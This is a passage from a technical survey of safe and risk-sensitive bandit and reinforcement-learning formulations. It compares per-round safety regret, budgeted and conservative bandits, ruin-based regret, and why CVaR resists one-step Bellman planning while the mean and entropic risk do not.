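Near-ties also make the logarithmic bound uninformative over realistic periods. At a tolerance of 0.21, the bound's leading term is 137 · log T, and the 150 mg dose accounts for about 124 of the 137. Over 50,000 rounds, this dose alone adds more than 1,300 to the bound, but giving it to every patient would add only 200 to the regret. The actual regret in the simulations was well below the bound.

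In those simulations, Thompson sampling did better than confidence bounds. The obvious version, however, draws a random cost for each arm from the learner's current beliefs and keeps the arm if the draw is at most α. This fails when the best arm's cost is exactly α, because the draw then excludes that arm a constant fraction of the time, however much data there is, and regret grows linearly. Chen and colleagues fix this by using a low quantile of those beliefs instead, which again favours keeping the arm.

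### What a limit on average cost permits

A more familiar way to handle costs is to limit their total. In *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013), the learner has a budget for each resource, and the process stops when the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. One example is a shop that tries out prices with limited stock. The benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows all the distributions, and it can earn much more than playing any single arm. Suppose there are d arms, each paying 1 and using one unit of its own resource, and B units of each resource. Playing a single arm earns B before its resource runs out, while taking turns among all the arms earns dB.

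If the resource is patient safety, this benchmark has an unpleasant property. Chen and colleagues show it with two arms whose mean reward and mean cost are

- arm 1: (1/2, 0),
- arm 2: (1, 1).

Take α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. A limit on total cost allows 1,000 units of harm. The best policy within that limit pulls arm 2 for 1,000 rounds and arm 1 for the other 9,000, and earns 5,500. Always pulling arm 1 earns 5,000, so a learner that never harms anyone has a regret of 500. In general, a learner that pulls arm 2 n times has

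- regret (1,000 − n)/2 against the best policy within the total limit, for n up to 1,000,
- regret 0.9 · n under the per-round definition.

No learner can keep both regrets sublinear, because low regret against the first benchmark requires giving about a tenth of the patients the harmful treatment, and the per-round definition adds 0.9 for each such patient. The doubly optimistic algorithm pulls arm 2 only seven times in 10,000 rounds and ten times in a million.

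Applying the limit separately in each round doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner choose a probability for each arm and requires the mixture's expected cost to be at most α in every round. The best mixture gives arm 2 a probability of 0.1, so over 10,000 rounds about 1,000 patients again get the harmful treatment.

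The mixture lets the learner start exploring safely. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the learner knows one arm with a cost c₀ below α. If c₀ is 0 and another arm's cost might be as high as 1, the learner can safely play that arm with probability α and learn from the occasional pull. Their algorithm uses upper confidence bounds for both reward and cost, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is √(KT)/(α − c₀), which grows as c₀ approaches α because the learner has to explore more slowly. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than the larger of √(KT) and 1/(α − c₀)², up to constants.

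Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, use mixtures in a similar way when the learner has prior beliefs about each arm's value. A mixture is safe if its expected value under those beliefs is at least that of a known safe arm, here zero. The learner can therefore explore an arm with expected value −1 by mixing it with an arm with expected value 2, as long as it chooses the first with probability at most 2/3. The mixture is safe for each person before the draw, but some people still get the worse arm.

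Chen and colleagues tested whether algorithms designed for average limits avoid unsafe arms in practice, using four arms, a tolerance of 0.5 and 50,000 rounds. In one case, the best policy, even among mixtures, was to always pull a particular safe arm. The doubly optimistic algorithm pulled the unsafe arm about 550 times, while the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Devanur for limits on the total each pulled it at least 8,000 times. Those two algorithms explore more because they have to search through all mixtures, a much larger set than the four arms.

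### Limits on every single action

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) requires every action to be safe, with high probability over the whole run. If the arms were unrelated, this requirement would stop all learning, because pulling a known safe arm gives no information about the others, and even one pull of an unknown arm might break the limit. The paper therefore represents actions as points in a space, and the expected loss and safety cost are both linear functions of the point. Both functions depend on the same unknown parameter vector, so trying one action gives information about nearby ones.

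The learner starts with a known bound on the size of the parameter vector, which guarantees that actions close enough to the origin are safe. It first tries random actions in that small region. It then keeps a set of parameter values that fit the data, allows only actions that are safe for all of them, and picks the most promising of these actions. The allowed region expands as the learner collects more data.

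The best action may lie outside the allowed region for some time, and Amani and colleagues call the resulting loss the "regret of safety". If the best action stays below the limit by a known margin, order log T random actions are enough to bring it inside the region, and total regret is about √T. If the margin is zero or unknown, the regret bound worsens to order T^(2/3). Exploring at random for n rounds adds regret of order n and leaves an error of order 1/√n in each later round, so total regret is about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is of order T^(2/3).

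In *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) compare such hard limits with soft ones for linear problems in which the learner observes both a noisy reward and a noisy cost. They sum lost reward and constraint violation separately, counting only the positive part of each round's term, so cautious rounds can't make up for a dangerous one. The maximum of two such terms lies between half their sum and their full sum, so both totals grow sublinearly exactly when the regret of Chen and colleagues does.

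Hard enforcement means zero violation with high probability, and it requires an action that the learner knows to be safe. Soft enforcement requires only that some safe action exists, and it allows violations whose total grows sublinearly in the number of rounds T. Under soft enforcement, Gangrade and Saligrama bound both regret and violation by order √(d³T) in d dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. With a known safe action, they get zero violation, and the regret bound is multiplied by a factor that grows as that action's safety margin shrinks. Their main advance is to pick each action by adding random noise to the estimates and solving ordinary linear programs, whereas earlier soft methods had to solve an NP-hard problem.

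They also cite a lower bound of order √T on the larger of the two sums, so the logarithmic rates for finitely many arms don't carry over to linear problems. This is plausibly because the best action usually lies on the boundary of the safe region. After t rounds the learner knows the boundary's position only to within about 1/√t, and these errors add up to order √T over T rounds. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) had already extended double optimism to linear problems. In its simulations, the optimistic method lost far less reward than pessimistic methods, with a mild increase in safety violations.

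All of these limits apply to mean costs. An arm that causes a cost of 1 for one patient in ten has a mean cost of 0.1 and is safe at α = 0.1. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead limits the *realised* cost of each round, and allows it to exceed the limit with at most a chosen probability. If that probability were 5%, the same arm would be unsafe, since its cost exceeds 0.1 in 10% of rounds. The shape of the distribution therefore matters again, this time for the cost. The learner starts with an action of size zero, which is always safe in that model.

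### Staying close to a default

A company that tests new versions of its website may care more about its revenue than about any one visitor. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) uses no separate cost signal. It requires the learner's running total of mean rewards to stay above a fixed share of what a default arm would have earned. If the default arm has mean reward μ₀ and the company can accept losing a fraction β of what it would earn, the total must be at least (1 − β)μ₀t after every round t.

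Each pull of the default arm adds βμ₀ to a reserve, and each pull that yields no reward subtracts (1 − β)μ₀. With β = 0.1, the learner needs nine pulls of the default arm to offset one pull that yields no reward. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the arm that UCB would pull and checks whether the reserve would stay positive even under a pessimistic estimate. If so, it pulls that arm. Otherwise, it pulls the default.

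Up to logarithmic factors, Conservative UCB's regret is √(KT) + K/(βμ₀). The second term comes from the safety requirement and barely grows with T. Wu and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable even if the requirement applies only at the end of the run. If β is of order 1/T, so that the company accepts only a constant total loss, this term is of order T and the learner can't learn in time. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) cites a similar result: if a learner sees only the reward of the arm it pulls, constant regret against one fixed arm means linear worst-case regret against the others. The paper also notes that a conservative requirement by itself permits linear regret, which Conservative UCB avoids by exploring whenever the reserve allows. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) studies the requirement for a learner that faces several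 tasks at once.

The last column of the table shows how often each benchmark pulls arm 2, the harmful arm, in 10,000 rounds when α = 0.1 and arm 1 is the safe or default arm.

| Formulation | What it penalises or forbids | What it assumes | Benchmark's pulls of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-round regret (Chen and colleagues) | Lost reward or excess cost in each pull | Some arm is safe | 0 |
| Total budget (Badanidiyuru and colleagues) | Lost reward; play stops once the budget is exceeded | Known budget, large enough to explore | 1,000 |
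| Limit on each mixture (Pacchiano and colleagues) | Lost reward; no mixture may exceed α on average | A known arm with cost below α | 1,000 |
| Limit on each action (Amani and colleagues) | Lost reward; no action may exceed the limit | Linear costs and a known safe region | 0, if the two arms are the only actions |
| Conservative (Wu and colleagues) | Lost reward; the running total must stay near the default's | A default arm | 10,000 |

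The conservative benchmark always pulls arm 2 because that arm has the higher reward and the definition includes no measure of harm. This benchmark suits a company whose only risk is losing revenue. A total budget suits quantities that add up, such as money or emissions. One patient's side effects can't be shared among the others, so only the two formulations with a zero in the last column protect each patient.

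### The regret of being ruined

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) contrasts constraints with an approach in which reward is the only objective and safety matters because high reward is impossible without it. Gambling fits this second approach. *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner an initial budget of b. Each pull of an arm adds 1 to the budget with probability p and subtracts 1 otherwise. If the budget reaches zero, the learner is ruined and the game ends.

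The chance of surviving forever on one arm follows from a classic argument. Let q be the chance that the budget ever falls one unit below its current level. Either the next pull loses, or it wins and the budget must then fall by two, so q = (1 − p) + p · q². For p above 1/2 the solution is q = (1 − p)/p. Ruin requires b such falls, so the chance of survival is

1 − ((1 − p)/p)ᵇ.

The learner's probability of survival is zero when p is at or below 1/2. When p = 0.55, it is 0.87 with b = 10 but only 0.18 with b = 1.

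Perotto and colleagues split regret into two parts. The part due to ruin is (ω⋆ − ω)/ω⋆, where ω is the learner's chance of survival and ω⋆ is the chance of survival if it always pulled the best arm. The other part is ordinary regret per pull, divided by the best arm's success probability and multiplied by ω/ω⋆, because a ruined learner stops pulling arms.

The experiment consisted of 2,000 runs of 5,000 rounds each, using ten arms with p between 0.45 and 0.55 and a budget of 10. Always pulling the best arm survived in 86% of runs, Thompson sampling in 36% and the original UCB algorithm in 25%. UCB tries all the arms heavily at the start, when the budget is smallest. A crude rule that pulls a random arm in a tenth of rounds and the arm with the best record in the rest survived in 37% of runs. It also had the lowest relative regret of all the learning algorithms, although its ordinary regret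 is linear because it never stops exploring at random.

The figures for relative regret, however, measure how far the final budget falls short of the best arm's, rather than using the two-part formula. The formula compares success probabilities, whereas the budget grows in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the success probability. By the formula, an arm with p = 0.5 is only 9% worse than one with p = 0.55, but its budget doesn't grow at all. With the reported survival rates, the formula gives UCB a relative regret of at most 0.76, compared with 0.91 from the budgets.

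*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) proves that no learner can make this regret small on every problem. For example, suppose the budget is 1, and one arm wins with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The learner doesn't know which is which, so its first pull is a guess. Averaged over the two possible labellings, it is ruined immediately half the time and can earn at most about 0.4 · T. Always pulling the good arm survives with probability 8/9 and earns about 0.71 · T. So for at least one labelling, the learner's regret is about 0.31 · T or more, however it plays after the first pull.

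Riou and colleagues therefore settle for Pareto-optimality, which means that no other policy does better on some problems without doing worse on others. Their policy builds up a reserve by first relying on arms that look good, then explores more freely. They prove that it is Pareto-optimal for rewards of −1, 0 and 1. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) instead adds a penalty for ruin and varies its size, which gives a range of policies that trade off survival against the final budget.

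When a reward can also be 0, the safest arm may differ from the arm with the highest mean. Survival depends on the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, and the mean depends on the difference. Suppose a careful arm wins with probability 0.1 and loses with probability 0.01, while a bold arm wins with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4. Starting from a budget of 1, three policies earn very different amounts over a long run:

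| Policy | Chance of survival | Mean reward per round if it survives | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the careful arm | 0.90 | 0.09 | about 0.08 · T |
| Always the bold arm | 0.33 | 0.20 | about 0.07 · T |
| Careful until the budget is large, then bold | about 0.90 | about 0.20 | about 0.18 · T |

The third policy earns more than twice as much as either arm alone because it takes the budget into account before each pull. Past choices change the budget, and the budget affects which choice is best now, so this bandit is already a small MDP, with ruin as a state that the learner can never leave. Perotto and colleagues left the extension to general MDPs for future work.

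## Can the definition be carried over by treating each policy as an arm?

In a bandit, v scores the distribution of a single reward. An episode of an MDP produces a reward at every step, and each action also affects later states and rewards. Extending safety-aware regret to MDPs therefore requires choosing which distribution v should score.

### Scoring each reward

The most direct extension applies v to the immediate reward of each action in each state. This fails even with two steps. At the first step, the learner chooses *steady* or *gamble*, both of which have an immediate reward of 0. Steady leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.5. With probability 0.9, gamble leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.7, and otherwise it leads to a state that gives a reward of 0. The two returns have the same distributions as the rewards of arms A and B above, so at τ = 0.1 steady has a CVaR of 0.5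 and gamble has a CVaR of 0. But every v gives the two actions the same score at the first step, so the learner has zero regret whichever it chooses.

A possible fix is to replace each immediate reward with its score and then plan with the Bellman equation. This accounts for where an action leads, but not for the risk in the transitions, which v doesn't score. In the example, all the risk lies in the transitions, because every state gives a fixed reward. The CVaR of a fixed reward is the reward itself, so the expected sum of scores is 0.5 for steady and 0.63 for gamble, and gamble becomes the benchmark at every tail level.

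Adding up scores can also exaggerate risk. Suppose an episode consists of ten pulls, either all of arm A or all of arm B. At τ = 0.1 each reward from B scores 0, so B gets a total of 0 and A gets 5. But B almost never gives ten zeros in one episode. Even in the worst tenth of episodes, an average of only 2.85 of B's ten rewards are 0. The CVaR of B's return is 5.01, slightly higher than A's.

### Scoring the return of a policy

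Both problems disappear if v scores the distribution of the whole return. Write Z(π) for the return of policy π over one episode, π⋆ for the policy whose return has the highest score, and πₖ for the learner's policy in episode k. The regret after K episodes is

R(K) = E[ Σₖ ( v(Z(π⋆)) − v(Z(πₖ)) ) ].

Each policy is now an arm, and each episode is one pull. With one state and H = 1, the formula reduces to the safety-aware regret of Aboutalebi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues define both regrets for CVaR.

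*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses this form of regret for scores that are weighted averages of the quantiles of the return. Equal weight on all quantiles gives the mean, and equal weight on only the lowest fraction τ gives CVaR. The definition also works for mean-variance and entropic risk, which aren't averages of this kind, because it only requires a score for each return distribution.

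In the two-step example at τ = 0.1, each episode in which the learner gambles adds 0.5 to the regret, just as each pull of arm B did. Alternating between equally good policies adds no regret, as in the bandit version. Cassel and colleagues call the corresponding sum in bandits a "proxy regret" and treat it as a step towards bounding the regret of the whole sequence.

### What the definition assumes

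An arm has a fixed reward distribution, so a policy can be treated as an arm only if its return distribution is also fixed. This requires the environment to reset after every episode. Each episode must then start either from the same state, as Wang and colleagues assume, or from a state drawn anew from a fixed distribution, as in the work of Bastani and colleagues.

With a random start, v is applied to a mixture of returns from different starting states. Suppose half of all patients begin in a state from which the return is always 0.2, and the other half in a state from which it is always 0.8. The return has a variance of 0.09, even though each patient's starting state determines their return. A mean-variance score therefore counts the difference between patients as risk. Whether it should depends on the purpose of the score. An alternative is to score the return from each starting state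 separately and then average the scores.

The definition also leaves open which policies compete for the title of π⋆. For the mean this hardly matters, because some Markov policy is always optimal. For other scores it can make the difference between zero and linear regret. Take an episode of two steps:

- The first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner has no choice.
- The second step begins in the same state either way. The learner can take a sure 0.4, or a risky action that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability.

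A Markov policy cannot take the first reward into account. At τ = 0.75, always taking the sure reward gives a CVaR of 0.73, and always taking the risky action gives 0.67. Choosing at random between them gives at most 0.73, because CVaR is convex. But a history-dependent policy that takes the risky action after a 0 and the sure reward after a 1 has a CVaR of 0.80. A learner that finds the best Markov policy therefore has no further regret against other Markov policies, but it still loses about 0.07 in every episode against history-dependent ones. Bastani et al. and Wang et al. both use the more demanding benchmark, which includes history-dependent policies.

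### A single run without resets

A run that never resets produces just one return, so the learner has no distribution of returns from which to estimate a score. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, Xia and Glynn (2022) instead apply CVaR to the distribution of single-step costs that a policy settles into in the long run. They have in mind an investor who dislikes large swings along the way, even if the final result varies little. They assume that this long-run distribution exists and doesn't depend on the starting state.

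Their method, restated here for rewards, uses the max form of CVaR. For a fixed b, it replaces every reward r with b − (b − r)⁺/τ. Finding the policy with the highest long-run average of these modified rewards is an ordinary MDP problem. The best b is a quantile of the one-step reward, so it must equal one of the MDP's possible rewards. With S states, A actions and a fixed reward for each action in each state, there are at most SA such values. Solving one MDP for each value and keeping the best result gives an optimal policy. It also follows that at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state.

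The same idea can be used for the opposite attitude to risk. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) averages the rewards above a low quantile, for a decision-maker who wants to ignore rare losses that no one can control.

A long-run distribution contains no information about the order of outcomes. A policy with one bad day in every ten gets the same score as a policy with a hundred consecutive bad days in every thousand. An investor who can survive one bad day but not a hundred in a row would need a score that depends on the running total.

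Another regret from the bandit literature already has a version for runs without resets. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, study a learner that is content with any arm whose mean reward exceeds a chosen level σ. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2025), in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the arm's mean by the long-run average reward ρ(π) of a policy. Each step under policy π then adds

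max( 0, σ − ρ(π) )

to the satisficing regret. They assume that the learner can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives this as an example of the structural assumptions that sublinear regret needs when there are no resets. It also makes the best long-run average the same from every starting state.

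Suppose the best policy averages 0.8 per step, the second-best 0.65 and all others at most 0.4. The level σ then determines what a learner can achieve:

| Level σ | Satisficing regret | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Constant | Linear if the learner settles on the second-best policy |
| 0.7 | Constant | Constant, because only the best policy is good enough |
| 0.9 | Linear, because no policy is good enough | Sublinear |

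"Constant" means that the expected total regret stays below a fixed number however long the run lasts. Ordinary regret generally keeps growing, because the learner must keep checking whether some other policy is better. The satisficing learner estimates the MDP from its data and computes the best policy for the estimate. If that policy's estimated average is at least σ, the learner plays it until it has visited all the states that the policy keeps returning to. Otherwise it collects more data on every action in every state. Playing an overrated policy therefore produces the data needed to correct its estimate, and underrating all the policies leads to more exploration. Both kinds of error become rare so quickly that the total regret they cause is finite in expectation. For the case in the last row, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner replace the exploration phase with a standard algorithm for ordinary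 regret.

Satisficing regret compares a policy's average reward with a required minimum, so it doesn't measure the risk in the policy's rewards. It shows, however, that a learner can treat policies as arms without resets. The learner follows one policy for a while, and the regret for that period is its length times the policy's shortfall. Switching policies adds a limited amount of regret because no state takes too long to reach. The same calculation could use Xia and Glynn's long-run CVaR as the score, but a regret bound would need a new proof because their method assumes a known MDP.

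### Bad episodes under low regret

As in a bandit, low regret doesn't make every episode safe. A total regret of 50 after 10,000 episodes could come from 100 episodes that each fall 0.5 short of the best score, or from a shortfall of 0.005 in every episode. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives drug treatment as an example where this difference matters, because a few severe complications aren't equivalent to many minor side effects. In the two-step example at τ = 0.1, a regret of 50 means 100 gambles, about ten of which yield no reward.

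The benchmark can be risky too. At τ = 0.5, gamble scores 0.56 and steady scores 0.5, so a learner with zero regret chooses gamble in every episode and gets nothing in one out of ten of them.

Dann and colleagues also show that an algorithm with optimal regret can choose bad policies infinitely often, at ever longer intervals. They propose a stricter standard called Uniform-PAC (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which the learner falls short by more than ε stays below a polynomial in 1/ε for all ε > 0 simultaneously. Their algorithm achieves this for the mean return, with a bound of order 1/ε² for small ε. The definition carries over to any v because it uses only the shortfall in each episode.

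A learner that permanently stops trying an action because it looks bad risks never discovering that unlucky data misled it. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can both keep expected regret sublinear on every problem and put a finite limit, with high probability, on the number of errors above a small enough ε. Uniform-PAC guarantees that limit but allows permanent failure with probability δ.

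### Billions of policies

Listing the policies and running a bandit algorithm on them, as the definition suggests, is infeasible for all but the smallest MDPs. A deterministic Markov policy picks one of A actions for each of S states at each of H steps, so there are A^(SH) such policies. With five states, three actions and four steps, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and trying each once at one episode per second would take 110 years. Fixing the start state makes the choices for the other four states irrelevant at the first step, but that still leaves 3¹⁶, or 43 million. If policies can also depend on the sequence of past states, even ignoring rewards, there are 3¹⁵⁶ from a fixed start, which is a 75-digit number.

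The bound that Aboutalebi and colleagues give for BESA+ contains a term proportional to the number of arms, so it isn't useful at this scale. Repairing the algorithm with more forced pulls would only increase that term. Any algorithm that treats arms as unrelated has the same problem, because it must try each arm to learn anything about it. *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls a similar reduction from MDPs to bandits "exponentially wasteful".

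What the learner observes during an episode makes an enormous difference. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, compare several cases for the mean return, with total rewards between 0 and 1. The table applies their formulas to five states, three actions and four steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| What the learner uses | Order of regret after K episodes | In this example |
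|---|---|---|
| Total reward, with each policy as an unrelated arm | A^(SH/2) · √K | 59,049 · √K |
| Total reward and the states visited | HSA · √K | 60 · √K |
| The states visited and the reward at each step | √(HSA) · √K | 7.7 · √K |

By these formulas, reducing the average regret per episode to 0.1 takes about 350 billion episodes in the first case and 6,000 in the last, although both have the same number of policies. If the learner sees only the total reward, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows exponentially with episode length. Zhuo and colleagues prove a lower bound of order A^(H/2) · √K, even with two states per step.

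Seeing the states helps the learner because all policies operate in the same MDP. If two policies take the same action in the same state, the next state has the same distribution under both, so data collected under one policy also helps evaluate the other. With five states and three actions, there are only 15 transition distributions to learn. A thousand episodes of four steps produce 4,000 transitions, or about 267 for each distribution if the learner spreads them evenly. In the same thousand episodes, the learner could try fewer than one in three million of the Markov policies.

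Bastani and colleagues pool the data in this way. Their algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state, whatever policy was in use, and pools the reward data in the same way. It can then estimate the return distribution of a policy it has never played, and hence the policy's score under any v. To encourage exploration, it shifts some of the estimated probability to an imaginary state that always pays the maximum reward, with a larger shift for actions it has less data about.

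Treating policies as arms can still work if the arms share data. Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, do this for MDPs in which only one sequence of states and actions leads to each state, as in a card game against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They assume that the learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. To estimate a policy's chance of ending in a given final state, the learner can use every past episode whose policy would have taken the actions leading to that state, whether or not the episode ended there. The resulting regret bound has one term for each final state instead of one for each policy. In tests on three games, the largest with millions of states, their algorithms consistently outperformed the alternatives. The algorithms score policies by the mean, but the same estimates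 give the probability of every possible return, so they could also be used to estimate CVaR or any other score.

Data from one policy does not always help evaluate another. Wang and colleagues construct MDPs with about A^(H−1) states and rewards only at the last step. Trying one path gives no information about the unknown rewards at the end of another, so the problem is a bandit with exponentially many arms.

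Even with good estimates of the transitions and rewards, the learner has to find the best of the 3.5 billion policies. When policies are ranked by mean return, the Bellman equation reduces this search to 20 choices among three actions, one for each state at each step. Bastani and colleagues assume the learner already has an algorithm for finding the policy with the best risk score, but for most choices of v the ordinary Bellman equation cannot provide such an algorithm.

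## Why can most risk measures not be optimised one step at a time?

The Bellman equation avoids comparing billions of policies by settling each choice separately, from the last step back to the first. For the mean, this needs only one number per state and action. Other scores may need more, because two return distributions with the same score can rank differently after other outcomes are mixed in. Marthe and colleagues therefore study the most generous version of backward planning, which keeps whole distributions and assumes that the planner knows the MDP:

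1. At the last step, find the reward distribution of every action in every state. In each state, keep the distribution with the highest score v.
2. Go back one step. For each state and action, mix the distributions kept for the possible next states, using the transition probabilities as weights, and add the immediate reward.
3. In each state, again keep the distribution with the highest score. Repeat until the first step.

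If this procedure fails for some v, no Bellman equation can plan exactly for that v, because the equation would use less information than the procedure does.

### A choice that looks different from the start

Optimising one step at a time fails in the following example, where the score is CVaR at τ = 0.4. With probability 0.2, the episode ends at once with a return of 0. Otherwise, the learner reaches state X and chooses between a certain return of 0.5 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

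At X, the worst 40% of the gamble's outcomes are the 15% that pay nothing and another 25% that pay 1. The gamble therefore scores 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, the certain option scores 0.5, and backward planning keeps the gamble. Over the whole episode the order is reversed:

| Choice at X | Chance of a return of 0 | Other return | CVaR at X | CVaR of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain option | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
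| Gamble | 0.32 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.20 |

Backward planning loses 0.05 in every episode, or 500 over 10,000 episodes. This regret grows linearly even though the planner is given the exact probabilities, so more data would not reduce it.

The error comes from using the wrong tail level at X. The 20% of episodes that end early make up half of the worst 40%. The other half must come from the 80% that reach X, so only the worst quarter of outcomes at X matters. At τ = 0.25, the gamble scores 0.4 and the certain option still scores 0.5. A planner that looks only forward from X cannot compute the right tail level, because that level depends on what could have happened elsewhere.

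This is an example of time inconsistency, which *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) names as one of the main obstacles to optimising CVaR. A learner that plans at the start to take the certain option abandons that plan if it recomputes the CVaR of its future return at X. Regret defined for whole policies evaluates the return as seen before the episode begins, so its benchmark policy keeps to the certain option, although one could argue that the learner is right to switch at X because the early ending can no longer happen. Measuring risk afresh at every step would remove the conflict, but it would change the objective and therefore the benchmark.

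### Two properties that backward planning needs

Step 2 of the procedure mixes a distribution with others and shifts it by a reward. Marthe and colleagues prove that v must respect both operations.

- **Independence.** Suppose v scores one distribution at least as high as another. Mixing both with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, must not reverse their order.
- **Translation.** Adding the same constant to every outcome of both distributions must not reverse their order either.

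In an MDP, independence means the best action in one state doesn't depend on what happens in states the learner might have reached instead. Translation means the best action doesn't depend on the reward collected so far.

The state-X example shows that CVaR violates independence, with a guaranteed return of 0 as the third distribution. CVaR does satisfy translation, because adding a constant to every outcome raises CVaR by that constant. Mean-variance also satisfies translation but violates independence.

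An expected utility, E[f(X)] for some increasing function f, always satisfies independence, because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities. But it usually fails translation. With f(x) = √x, for example, a certain 0.36 has utility 0.6 and a coin toss between 0 and 1 has expected utility 0.5, so the certain amount is better. If the learner has already collected a reward of 1, the certain amount gives √1.36 ≈ 1.17 and the toss gives (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21, so the toss is better. Backward planning would choose the certain amount in both cases.

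### Only the mean and entropic risk remain

Marthe and colleagues prove that very few scores satisfy both properties. In undiscounted MDPs with a finite horizon, the only continuous scores that backward planning always optimises exactly are the mean, entropic risk, and any score that ranks distributions in the same order as one of these. A score is continuous here if moving a little probability a short distance changes it only a little. Keeping whole distributions therefore doesn't make exact planning work for any more scores.

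The proof is short enough to sketch. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern says that a continuous score with the independence property ranks distributions in the same order as some expected utility E[f(X)]. Let φ(h) be the certain amount that is exactly as good as a coin toss between 0 and h. By translation, x + φ(h) must be exactly as good as a toss between x and x + h, whatever x is:

f(x + φ(h)) = ½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h).

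Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 gives

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) · f′(x).

The factor 4φ″(0) is the same for every x, so f is either linear, which gives the mean, or exponential, which gives entropic risk. In economic terms, the learner's aversion to risk must not change as it gets richer.

Entropic risk passes the translation test because exp(λ(c + X)) = exp(λc) · exp(λX), and a common factor doesn't affect a comparison. It has its own Bellman equation, which Howard and Matheson published in 1972:

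Qₕ(s, a) = U(R(s, a)) + (1/λ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(λ · max Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′)),

where U is the entropic risk of the immediate reward. In the state-X example, the certain option is better than the gamble if λ is below about −3.47, and the gamble is better for λ between −3.47 and 0. This holds both at X and from the start of the episode. At λ = −4, for example, the certain option leads by 0.50 to 0.45 at X and by 0.29 to 0.28 over the whole episode.

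The theorem depends on continuity. The worst possible return is discontinuous, because a tiny chance of disaster can change it completely, yet it is easy to plan for backwards by adding the lowest possible reward to the lowest of the next states' worst cases. It is also the limit of CVaR as τ goes to zero, so CVaR is difficult only strictly between the worst case and the mean. Quantiles are also discontinuous, but Marthe and colleagues note that they fail independence.

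### What changes with discounting

Many MDPs multiply a reward received after t steps by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1. Backward planning then also multiplies the future return by γ at each step, so v must rank returns the same way after they are rescaled. Entropic risk doesn't, because multiplying the outcomes by γ has the same effect on the ranking as replacing λ with γλ. The mean is the only continuous score that remains.

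Entropic risk can still be optimised one step at a time if the learner uses a different λ at each step, a method Marthe and colleagues trace to Chung and Sobel in 1987. A learner that starts with risk parameter λ should plan with λγᵗ after t steps. With λ = −4 and γ = 0.9, it should take the certain option if it reaches X after one step, when λγᵗ is −3.6, but the gamble if it reaches X after two steps, when λγᵗ is −3.24. The best action therefore depends on the step number even in a run without a fixed end, and the learner becomes almost indifferent to risks in the distant future.

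Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) argue in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that this is a reason to avoid discounting. They show that for entropic risk, when runs are undiscounted and eventually end under any policy, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state.

### Adding the stock to the state

For CVaR, the remedy starts from its max form. The best CVaR that any policy can achieve is

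max over b of { b − (1/τ) · min over policies of E[(b − Z)⁺] },

where Z is the return. For a fixed target b, the inner problem is to minimise the expected shortfall of the return below b. This is an expected utility problem, so independence holds. Translation fails, because the reward collected so far determines how far away the target is. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott solved this by making that reward part of the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the added quantity the stock. In an undiscounted episode, the method comes down to this:

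1. Fix a target b and add the stock, which starts at 0, to every state.
2. Replace all rewards by a single penalty at the end of the episode, equal to the shortfall of the final stock below b.
3. Find the policy with the smallest expected penalty, using the ordinary Bellman equation.
4. Repeat for other values of b, and keep the policy for which b minus 1/τ times the expected shortfall is highest.

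When there are finitely many possible returns, the best b is one of them. In the state-X example this leaves 0, 0.5 and 1. A target of 0 gives a score of 0, and the other two give:

| Target b | Shortfall at X, certain option | Shortfall at X, gamble | Better choice | Shortfall over the episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.075 | Certain option | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | Gamble | 0.32 | 0.20 |

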